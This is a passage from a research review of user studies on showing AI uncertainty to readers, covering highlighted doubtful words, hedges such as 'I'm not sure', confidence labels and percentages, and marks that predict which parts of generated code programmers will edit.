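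The diagram, by contrast, left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. Participants who saw it were less likely to open a link (31.8%, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information) or search the web (24.7%, compared with 34.2%). One did not verify the answers because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Participants may have taken the diagram's scores to mean that the system had already checked the answers.

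The diagram may have spared people some searches that would only have confirmed a right answer. People who saw it searched the web to check 33.9% of the wrong answers but only 15.7% of the right ones, whereas the group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference between the two. However, the people who saw the diagram were no more accurate than the other groups.

Checking often failed in this experiment because the questions were very hard. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. Highlighting an answer as uncertain will not help readers much if they check a medical web page and still cannot tell whether the answer is wrong.

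If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, highlighting uncertain words would raise their accuracy from about 81% to 86%, because they would accept more of its right answers. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, highlighting made people less willing to follow good advice, so it would lower their accuracy with a more accurate AI. Neither change would mean that readers had become better at finding errors.

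### Marking doubtful text or removing it

Designers can also choose how many passages to mark, or hide doubtful text instead of marking it. Two IBM studies compared such displays, but they measured people's opinions of the displays and did not test whether people rejected errors.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. In the first, participants saw a question about Beyoncé's films, an answer that was about half wrong, and a source text to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer and then six marked versions. These marked either phrases or single terms, in one of three ways: a colour from red to green on everything, a colour on doubtful parts only, or a numerical score on everything. The second experiment used answers to a medical question and a human resources question.

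Average trust in the system was 2.63 out of 7 for the plain answer and between 3.21 and 3.62 for the marked versions. In the second experiment, trust rose significantly for five of the six designs. The higher ratings do not mean that people believed more false statements, since participants may have given the system credit for marks that exposed errors in the answer.

People who had thought the plain answer was mostly accurate trusted it less when they saw the marks, while those who had thought it inaccurate trusted it more. Do and colleagues suggest that marks can bring trust closer to the right level. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the plain answer highly for accuracy. Some of the change in trust may have happened without the marks, because people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a less extreme second one.

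Participants liked colour on every phrase best. In the first experiment, they also rated the answer's accuracy as easier to judge with it than with plain text (4.74 against 4.29 out of 7). The difference in the second experiment was smaller and could be due to chance. In that experiment, a score on every term lowered the ease rating from 4.81 to 3.57. Clutter is a likely reason, since the answers had 17 or 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first experiment.

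The marks in these experiments were also much better than any real detector could provide. In the first, the researchers wrote the answer themselves and set the scores by comparing it with the source. In the second, they planted errors in a correct answer, and a program scored each part by its similarity to the correct version, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't have.

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested whether readers should see doubtful text at all. Their 148 participants answered questions about people after reading biographies that ChatGPT had written. Human annotators had already labelled the facts in these biographies as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers' example is the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", in which the move is doubtful. They compared five ways of presenting such a sentence:

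| Display | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain | The original sentence |
| Doubtful text marked | The original sentence, with the move to Paris in orange |
| Reliable text marked | The original sentence, with the studies in blue |
| Doubtful text removed | "He studied architecture [..]" |
| Doubtful text made vague | He studied architecture and moved to another country in the 1950s |

A language model produced the vague version by rewriting each inaccurate fact in less precise terms and combining it with the accurate ones. The researchers then corrected the result by hand. Removing doubtful text or making it vague led to higher trust than the other displays, and people did not rate the answers as worse.

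Higher trust is reasonable if the remaining text is true, and the human labels ensured that most of it was. A real detector would miss some errors and delete some correct claims. In the previous section's example, a report has 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and a detector flags seven of the errors and 13 correct claims. Deleting everything it flags would leave 80 claims with three errors. This would lower the error rate from 10% to just under 4%, even for a reader who checks nothing, while marking the same claims would help only readers who act on the marks.

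However, the reader loses 13 correct claims and cannot recover them by checking. Readers would also trust the text more, even though three errors remain. Vague wording preserves some of the lost information, because a correct date that the detector wrongly flags would survive as a decade, but it does not fix the errors that the detector misses.

### Ranked marks on long answers

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of marking doubtful passages in long answers. The 18 participants, all regular LLM users, imagined they were preparing background material for a teammate. They reviewed a long answer by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and could check only five passages, for example on Wikipedia or by asking another model.

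Each participant reviewed one answer with each display. The simpler display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, marked passages ranging from a single word to a pair of sentences that might conflict, and listed them by priority. For each passage, it explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it. The same scoring program produced the sentence labels and most of U-Lens's priorities.

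| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct passages, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Judgments of checked passages that were right | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

With U-Lens, almost every passage people checked contained an error, and they finished sooner and reported less mental effort and frustration. Their judgments also improved, but in such a small group the improvement could be due to chance. Their judgments were still right only 72.5% of the time, so pointing readers to a passage with an error did not ensure that they would recognise what was wrong with it.

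Both displays showed uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether either works better than plain text. The results also leave out the number of errors remaining in the answer after the five checks, the figure that would matter to the teammate. The researchers had excluded answers with almost no errors. If a stronger model made only one mistake in a long answer, at least four of the five checks would go to correct passages, however good the ranking was.

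In interviews, thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a person's birthplace. But six worried that following the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages, which offset some of the time the marks saved.

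### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the marks were better in some experiments than in others. Spatharioti et al. arranged for most wrong numbers to have low probabilities and most right ones high. Bo et al. and Villavicencio et al. used token probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without arranging this, and these scores often reflect a choice of wording. Villavicencio et al. say overconfident scores are one likely reason accuracy did not improve.

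None of these experiments isolated the effect of the marks' accuracy, which would require giving different readers accurate and inaccurate marks on the same text. U-Lens directed people to real errors far more often than the sentence labels did, but it also added rankings, explanations and advice, any of which could have saved time. An experiment with programmers comes closer because it compared marks based on two different scores.

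The results also fit the idea that marks help most when checking is quick and decisive. In the car-buying task, people could get the true measurements by asking one more question. In the medical experiment, people could search the web but often couldn't settle the question. Bo and colleagues did not allow outside checking, so their participants could respond to a red word only by trusting the advice less. This may explain why highlighting made them follow both good and bad advice less often. But the three experiments differed in their models, questions and participants, and none varied the difficulty of checking while keeping the rest the same.

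The type of error may matter as well. A wrong measurement is a single number that a program can mark and a reader can look up, but the mistake in an argument may not be in any particular word. In "The witnesses were tired, so they were mistaken", every word is common and each half could be true, but the conclusion does not follow. Marking improbable words would probably miss this error. The reader's needs matter too. Spatharioti and colleagues note that someone who wants only a rough figure, such as the calories in a food, may reasonably accept a number marked as doubtful.

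Only Bo and colleagues tested the same aids on the same people in two tasks. The disclaimer helped on the logic questions but not on the jars, and withholding the answer reduced the use of good advice much more for the jars than for the logic questions. The aids' effects therefore depend on the task, but the experiment can't show which feature of the task is responsible, because the two tasks differed in the length of the advice, the form of the answer and how the researchers measured reliance.

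The remaining explanation is that readers assume unmarked text is reliable. This would account for the higher agreement with wrong answers in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, and U-Lens users described the same habit in their comments.

There is better evidence that marks explicitly signalling support reassure readers. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models highlighted the facts from a question that their answers relied on. The highlights helped participants with limited time recognise right answers faster and more accurately, but also tended to make people believe that wrong answers were right. Signs of high confidence can be misread in a similar way. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that the AI had "double-checked" its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

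Leaving text unmarked is a weaker signal than highlighting its support, and readers may interpret the two differently. Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment allows a partial comparison. Of the two groups that saw highlighting, one saw high-probability numbers marked green and the other saw them unmarked. The green marks did not reduce accuracy, but most of the wrong numbers were marked red, so few could have been green. A direct test would plant errors in unmarked passages and compare how often readers catch them with how often other readers do when the same text has no marks at all. None of these experiments included that comparison.

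## Confidence given in words, labels or a single score

A system can also attach one message to a whole answer, such as "I'm not sure, but…", a "low confidence" label or "30% confident". This can help readers decide whether to check the answer, but it doesn't show which parts to check. If an answer contains 20 claims and one of them is false, a reader who takes the warning seriously still has to check all 20.

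The drawback disappears when the answer makes only one claim. Most answers to yes-or-no questions do, and most of the experiments used short questions of this kind. But a single score doesn't always help. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, it had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy, although it lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5.

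### Hedges written into the answer

The best evidence in favour of stated doubt comes from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment by some of the researchers who later tested source links. They asked 404 US crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine, "AI system A", which were taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The AI's answers included links, and all participants could search the web.

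One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
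|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, all answers | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answers correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The 58.4% for the group without AI is the share of their answers that happened to match the AI's. First-person hedges reduced agreement by six points and raised accuracy by nine, and both changes were statistically significant. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who never saw the AI's answers were the most accurate, because the AI was right only half the time and they used their own web searches for 93% of their answers.

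Hedges had little effect on the average time per question. But people in the impersonal group spent longer on hedged answers than on unhedged ones (2.23 minutes versus 1.84). The difference in the first-person group was in the same direction but smaller, and it could be due to chance.

Hedges placed at random improved accuracy, probably because people could look things up to check whether the AI was right. Within the first-person group, they reported using a web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Bo and colleagues' participants had no such way to find the correct answer when they doubted the AI.

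### Why "I'm not sure" did better than "It's not clear"

To explain the advantage of the first person, Kim and colleagues cite persuasion research that found first-person messages involve the recipient more. Their own data suggest something more specific when converted into agreement rates and split into hedged and unhedged answers, as in the table below.

| | Agreement rate, AI right | Agreement rate, AI wrong |
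|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Adding an impersonal hedge to a wrong answer reduced agreement with it by 15 points, compared with 8 points for a first-person hedge. The first-person group still did better overall because its members also agreed with fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge (56.4%, compared with 67.0% in the group that never saw a hedge).

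People may therefore have taken "I'm not sure" as a warning about the system and "It's not clear" as a warning about the question. Their explanations fit this interpretation. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

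This explanation is tentative because the split by right and wrong answers was exploratory, and each person contributed only about two answers to each combination. The two kinds of hedge also did not differ significantly in overall agreement or accuracy. The experiment shows that first-person hedges were better than no hedges, but not that they were better than impersonal ones.

The benefit also depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, adding a first-person hedge to an answer at random would lower accuracy by about 2 points, and adding an impersonal one by about 10. Even if first-person hedges appeared on every wrong answer and no right one, they would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points, because few answers would be wrong and people would still accept nearly half of those. Readers might respond more strongly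 once they learned that the hedges were reliable, but participants in this experiment had no chance to learn that.

### What the model's confidence is and what readers think it is

A more useful hedge would appear when the model's internal confidence is low. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's own probabilities.

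GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered short trivia questions. For multiple choice, confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, it was P(True), the probability that the model would label its own answer "True".

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's confidence | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
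| Calibration error: readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
| AUROC: model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence separated them much better, so the explanations left out useful information about the models' errors.

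Steyvers and colleagues also found that readers overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. They deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions used in the experiment. A reader who sensibly expected the usual accuracy would have looked overconfident in the model. The choice of questions can't easily explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

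In a further experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's actual confidence. Readers' estimates rose with the stated confidence and with the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest version contained only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers gave the highest estimates to the long explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with them (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the shortest version). A long explanation can therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at its beginning.

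The "matched wording" rows show results for a simulated system whose wording follows the model's confidence. Participants saw randomly assigned wording, and the researchers kept only the ratings in which that wording happened to suit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" suited a confidence of 65% or less, and "sure" suited anything above 75%.

Matching the wording closed more than half of the gap between readers' AUROC and the model's for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and about a third of it for PaLM 2. Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which inflates these figures. But the improvement did not depend entirely on that choice, since AUROC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

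Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Their answers matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

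The method also needs a reliable measure of confidence, and the confidence a model states may not be reliable. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it tends to write an explanation that makes the answer look likely. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about the confidence models report. A developer can partly avoid this problem by computing the confidence separately and telling the model which wording to use, as in these experiments, but this requires an extra request to the model.

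### What readers take "confidence" to mean

A percentage looks more exact than a phrase, but readers may not agree on what it measures. Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees several designs for a chatbot's confidence, including labels and percentages. Everyone wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages, but they understood the number in different ways:

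- the probability that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer.

Several people switched between meanings during a single interview, though each meaning calls for a different response. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A chatbot could accurately show "60%" as the probability that the whole answer is right or "95%" as the expected share of correct claims. A reader who mistakes the 95% for the probability that everything is right will check too little.

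Readers judge a confidence phrase against the system's usual way of speaking. In one of the trivia games in Zhou and colleagues' study, 50 participants interacted with two agents, one that used only confident and moderately confident phrases and one that used only moderate and doubtful ones. People relied on the same moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…", 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% of the time when they came from the doubtful one. Even when a phrase matches a model's accuracy, how much people rely on it can therefore depend on the model's earlier phrasing.

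How people interpret an expression of confidence also depends on the subject. In another game run by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on moderately confident answers 58.5% of the time for mathematics questions and 49.6% of the time for law. The researchers suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation, although a language model may not be calculating at all.

In these games, people relied on the agents 95.2% of the time after a confident phrase and 9.6% of the time after a doubtful one. But they never saw the agents' answers, so they had little other information to use. In the medical experiment, people saw a full answer with an explanation and links, and hedging changed their agreement much less.

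People also tend to rely on answers that come with no stated confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people rely heavily on a model's answers by default, and Zhou and colleagues left plain statements out of their games because people rarely override them. If a system hedges only some answers, readers may therefore assume the others have been checked. One participant in the medical experiment said that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time".

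Most of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the AI hedged because it couldn't answer the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the hedges had nothing to do with accuracy and that the AI's makers had added them to make it seem more human or to avoid legal liability. A reader who thinks a hedge is a legal formality has little reason to check the answer.

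### Labels, percentages and source icons

In Warren and colleagues' survey, most respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, especially for health (79%), legal (77%) and financial (72%) questions. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. It contained a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong gardening answer, for example, was to water the plant every day. The researchers compared six displays:

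- no indicator
- a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree…".

Answers were assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether they were right. Across the four displays that expressed confidence, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62, a small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference between right and wrong answers was just as small, with right answers also rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

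Labels and source icons produced slightly higher trust than percentages, but no display differed significantly from showing no indicator. The interviewees, however, preferred percentages. Percentages may have been rated lower because 85% makes a 15% chance of error explicit, while "high confidence" leaves it unstated. One interviewee wanted 100% for a question about medication.

After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the answer had been right. The type of indicator then no longer had a significant effect on trust, while the correctness of the answer had a very large one. This is reasonable, since a confidence indicator is of little use to someone who already knows whether the answer is right. The result also fits earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), they found that stated confidence affects what people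 believe about an AI's answers, but that observed accuracy has a stronger effect on whether people accept those answers.

Trust fell more on average after high-confidence displays (by 0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (by 0.41), and it fell most when a confident answer proved wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers err on the side of low confidence. That would protect the chatbot's reputation, but it could also lead people to reject more correct answers, which the experiment did not measure.

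The experiment measured participants' impressions rather than their decisions. Participants had no question of their own to answer, could not open the sources and had nothing to lose by believing a wrong answer. Each saw only one screenshot, so they could not learn whether the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy. The small effects are therefore weak evidence of how people would use a well-calibrated label on a chatbot they knew.

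### Stated doubt next to a citation

If readers can't correct a doubtful answer from memory, a hedge is most useful when it leads them to check. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested this in a pilot study with six participants, who answered trivia questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. Its answers came with or without "I'm not sure", and with a citation that either supported the answer or led to an unrelated page. Participants could click a button to view the source but could not search elsewhere.

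People viewed the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After viewing a source, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. The hedge seems to have prompted people to check the source, and what they saw there affected whether they accepted the answer.

However, the hedge had much less effect on what people finally accepted. Acceptance fell from 60% to 50% with unrelated citations and from 63% to 57% with supporting ones. Sohn and colleagues did not report significance tests, and six people are too few to tell these differences from chance. They also did not separate acceptance of right and wrong answers, so the study can't show whether the hedge reduced overreliance.

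The published averages also suggest that when participants did not open the sources, they accepted almost all the answers with unrelated citations but only about 62% of those with supporting ones. There is no obvious reason for this gap, since they had not seen the sources. It may reflect the tiny sample or the way the averages were calculated.

The larger medical experiment only partly supports the idea that doubt prompts checking. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported more web searches, but they didn't click the AI's own links more often. An AI that sounds unsure may lead people to look for evidence elsewhere, which participants in the pilot study could not do.

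## Predicting which parts of generated code a person will edit

Programmers often have to change some of the code they accept from a model, so useful highlighting would show them where. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that generation probability is the wrong basis for this highlighting. A token may have a low probability only because there were other equally good options, such as different names for a new variable, while the programmer wants to know how likely the token is to need changing.

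Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore marked tokens by their edit probability:

**Edit probability** = people who changed or deleted the token ÷ people who corrected the code

If four of six programmers change a token, its edit probability is 67%. An edit model predicts this number for each token.

### An edit model for three programming tasks

The code came from OpenAI's Codex, a 2022 model far weaker than current ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave it easy problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and kept three for which its code was useful but wrong. They asked nine programmers at a large technology company to correct the code, with six working on each problem. The programmers had unit tests, which check whether the code gives the right results on sample inputs.

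A token counted as edited if a programmer changed or deleted at least one of its characters, or commented it out. The edit model was a record of how many of the six programmers had edited each token. It marked tokens that at least four had edited, a total of 203 characters across the three problems. For comparison, the researchers made a second set of marks on tokens with a generation probability below 0.694. They chose this threshold because it marked almost the same amount of text (205 characters).

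One problem, Base 7, requires a function that converts whole numbers to base 7. For example, 100 becomes 202, because 2 × 49 + 0 × 7 + 2 = 100. Codex's function used the right method but added an extra "0" to every result, so it would turn 100 into 2020. The edit model marked only that "0", and deleting it was enough to pass the tests. The probability marks were on correct words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return".

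In Most Common Word, the edit model marked exactly the two errors that needed fixing. The probability marks included one of them, along with a comment and some correct code. The third problem, Ugly Number, needed far more work. Codex's approach was right, but its code used some words and punctuation that don't exist in Python, the required language. Most of the edit model's marks were on this problem, so the two kinds of marks were equal in total but not on each problem.

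### What the marks changed

Thirty other programmers from the company then solved all three problems, one without marks, one with probability marks and one with edit marks. The researchers randomised the order and which display went with each problem. Participants had ten minutes per problem and could run the unit tests at any time.

| | No marks | Probability marks | Edit marks |
|---|---|---|---|
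| Minutes per problem | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Marked tokens left unedited | | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Unmarked tokens left unedited | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Usefulness of the marks (1–7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

People were significantly faster with edit marks than with probability marks. Neither differed significantly from no marks, though edit marks came close (p = 0.066). People also added significantly fewer characters with edit marks than without marks. They left far fewer of the marked tokens unedited with edit marks than with probability marks and rated edit marks as more useful, and both differences were significant.

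The differences in tests passed were not significant, although edit marks had the highest average on all three problems and probability marks the lowest. Without marks and with probability marks, 70% of attempts ran out of time, compared with 44% with edit marks, so the time limit probably hid part of the difference in speed. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, everyone who finished in time passed all the tests, whatever marks they saw, so differences in tests passed on these two problems reflect who finished.

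People might have edited the marked tokens anyway, so Vasconcelos and colleagues also checked how often the same tokens were edited without marks. Programmers left 53.5% of the edit model's chosen tokens unedited when they were unmarked and 35.3% when they were marked, so the marks did prompt extra edits. For tokens with low generation probabilities, the figures were 76.8% and 73.9%. Programmers mostly ignored marks that gave them nothing to fix. One said there was a mark on "every two or three lines", which amounted to noise.

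Edit marks do not seem to have made people leave more of the unmarked code alone. In the table, 87.1% of unmarked tokens survived, compared with 79.3% of tokens in the group without marks, but only the second figure includes the tokens most in need of editing. The published averages imply that excluding those tokens would raise it to about 87%.

However, leaving unmarked code alone is a mistake when it contains an error. In Base 7, deleting the extra "0" made the function pass all the tests but left it wrong for one special case. Three of the nine people with edit marks submitted code with this fault, as did three of ten with probability marks and two of eleven without marks. The three with edit marks submitted it sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 minutes for those with probability marks and 7.53 for those without marks. These groups are too small to show that the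 marks encouraged overreliance, but several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted".

The fault in Base 7 was missing code for the special case, so there were no tokens to mark. This is a limit of any method that marks tokens. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting a sign in the margin where code may be missing, but they did not test this.

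In interviews after the tasks, participants disliked a single score for the whole piece of code because it wouldn't help them find the errors. They also saw little use in exact percentages on individual tokens, though some liked darker shading for more doubtful tokens. Some participants wanted to know why a token was marked, since they couldn't tell whether to delete it, change it or add something beside it.

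### Why the result is a best case

The edit model had records of people correcting the same code that the participants saw. No coding assistant has this information when it writes new code, because several programmers would need to correct each suggestion before the user saw it. The experiment therefore shows how programmers could benefit from accurate edit predictions, but it does not show that a system can make them.

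Even these predictions were too high. At least 67% of the first group had edited each marked token, but when the second group saw the same tokens without marks, they edited only 46.5% of them. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the small first group and the ten-minute limit. With only six people per problem, some tokens reach four edits by chance, and selecting the most-edited tokens favours these.

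The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of edit probability. On Base 7 and Most Common Word, the edit model marked only one or two places, while the probability marks were more scattered, so some of the benefit may have come from having fewer marks to inspect. All three pieces of code contained errors, so the experiment can't show how edit marks affect people when the code is correct, such as whether a false alarm leads them to break working code.

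### Using alternative programs to guess what the programmer wants

One way to predict edits in new code is to let the model's other attempts stand in for programmers. A model can continue the same file in many plausible ways, and any of these continuations might be what the programmer has in mind. If most of them differ from the suggested code at the same point, the programmer will probably want to change it there. Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, turned this idea into a method:

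1. Generate 31 continuations of the unfinished file and choose the most probable one as the suggestion.
2. Compare the suggestion with every continuation, as if each were the code the programmer wanted, to see which tokens the programmer would keep or delete.
3. Score each possible set of marks against each continuation. An unmarked token earns 1 point if the programmer would keep it and loses 1 if not. A marked token earns less when it is right, for example 0.7, because the programmer wastes time checking it. It also loses less when it is wrong, for example 0.3, because the programmer is already looking there.
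4. Choose the set of marks with the highest average score.

Suppose the programmer would keep a token with probability *q*. Leaving it unmarked scores *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, and marking it scores 0.7*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.3. Marking scores higher when *q* is below 0.7. If 20 of the 31 continuations keep the token, *q* is about 0.65. The token then scores 0.29 without a mark and 0.35 with one, so the program marks it. A developer who wants fewer marks can change the points for each outcome.

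The experiments used more complicated scoring, which added a penalty for each separate edit, since finding the place to edit takes effort. Each mark also had to cover a complete piece of code, such as a whole expression. The program therefore can't choose marks one token at a time, so it uses an optimisation method that finds good marks for each continuation separately, then repeatedly adjusts the scores to bring the marks into agreement.

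Comparing whole continuations can reveal problems that token probabilities miss. Suppose a model generates a made-up file name, "results.csv", and uses it again ten lines later. The first use has a low probability because many other names were plausible, but the second has a high one because it repeats the first. A programmer whose file has another name must change both, but a system that marks improbable tokens would mark only the first. Other continuations would probably use different names in both places, so comparing them could reveal both edits.

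Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 45,000 examples from real files in Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python. They hid part of each file, had a model with 5 billion parameters suggest the missing code, and checked whether the method's marks matched the places where the suggestion differed from the original. The method had an F1 score of 72.1 out of 100, compared with 64.4 for the best threshold on token probability. Its lead was much smaller on the researchers' own points system, where it scored 84.4 and a simpler rule scored 83.5. That rule marks tokens once the joint probability of the suggestion up to that point falls below 70%.

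The original file is an imperfect guide to what a programmer would edit, because its author never saw the suggestion and might have kept code that did the same job differently. The method also depends on the model's continuations including the code programmers want, in roughly the right proportions. If all 31 continuations contain the same bug, the program will leave it unmarked, just as semantic entropy fails to detect a misconception that the model repeats every time.

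Choosing the marks also took between one second and one minute, too long for suggestions that appear as someone types. Johnson and colleagues report that a separate model trained to imitate the marks could produce them in real time with comparable accuracy. They did not test the marks with programmers, so there is no evidence that the higher F1 score would produce the benefits that Vasconcelos and colleagues found.

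### Learning from minimal repairs

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) uses automatic repairs in place of human edits. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 7B attempted 1,775 programming problems that came with tests. When a solution failed, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, tried to fix it with as few changes as possible. The repair models could see the failed tests and, where one existed, a correct solution. Gros and Devanbu kept the smallest repair that passed every test and labelled the tokens it changed.

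In one example, GPT-4o wrote a function that shifts the digits of a number in a circle. The function should reverse the digits only if the shift is greater than the number of digits, but the code used ">=" and so also reversed them when the two were equal. The repair changed only that token, so ">=" was labeled "edited" and every other token was labeled "kept".

When a repair inserts new code, the token just after the insertion counts as edited, even if it stays the same. A method that learns from these labels can therefore point to places where code is missing, such as the special case in Base 7.

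Minimal repairs include only the changes needed for the code to work, so they omit other edits a programmer might make, such as renaming a badly named variable. Omitting such edits is an advantage if the purpose is to expose errors, since marking matters of taste could distract from them.

Gros and Devanbu compared four ways to estimate the probability that the repair would keep a token or line:

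- **Token probability:** For a line, they used its least probable token.
- **Resampling:** The model wrote five more solutions. If three of them kept a token, its score was 60%. A line's score was the average for its tokens.
- **Stated confidence:** The model gave a number from 0 to 1 for each line of its own code.
- **Probe:** A separate Qwen model read the finished code, and a small classifier learned to predict repairs from its hidden states. To score a line, the program first reduced each token's hidden state to 32 numbers, then took the highest value of each number across the line.

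They judged the estimates by the Brier skill score, which compares a method's Brier score with that of a forecaster who always gives the average:

**Brier skill score** = 1 − (the method's Brier score ÷ *p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of lines that the repairs kept. If *p* is 80%, always predicting 80% gives a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A method with a Brier score of 0.128 would have a skill score of 0.2. The skill score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting *p*, and negative for anything worse.

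The table shows the results for lines of GPT-4o's code. Rescaling adjusts the probabilities with a simple formula fitted to labelled examples. It can correct a method that is too confident overall, but it doesn't change how the method ranks the lines.

| Method | Skill score | Skill score after rescaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Resampling | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
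| Stated confidence | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

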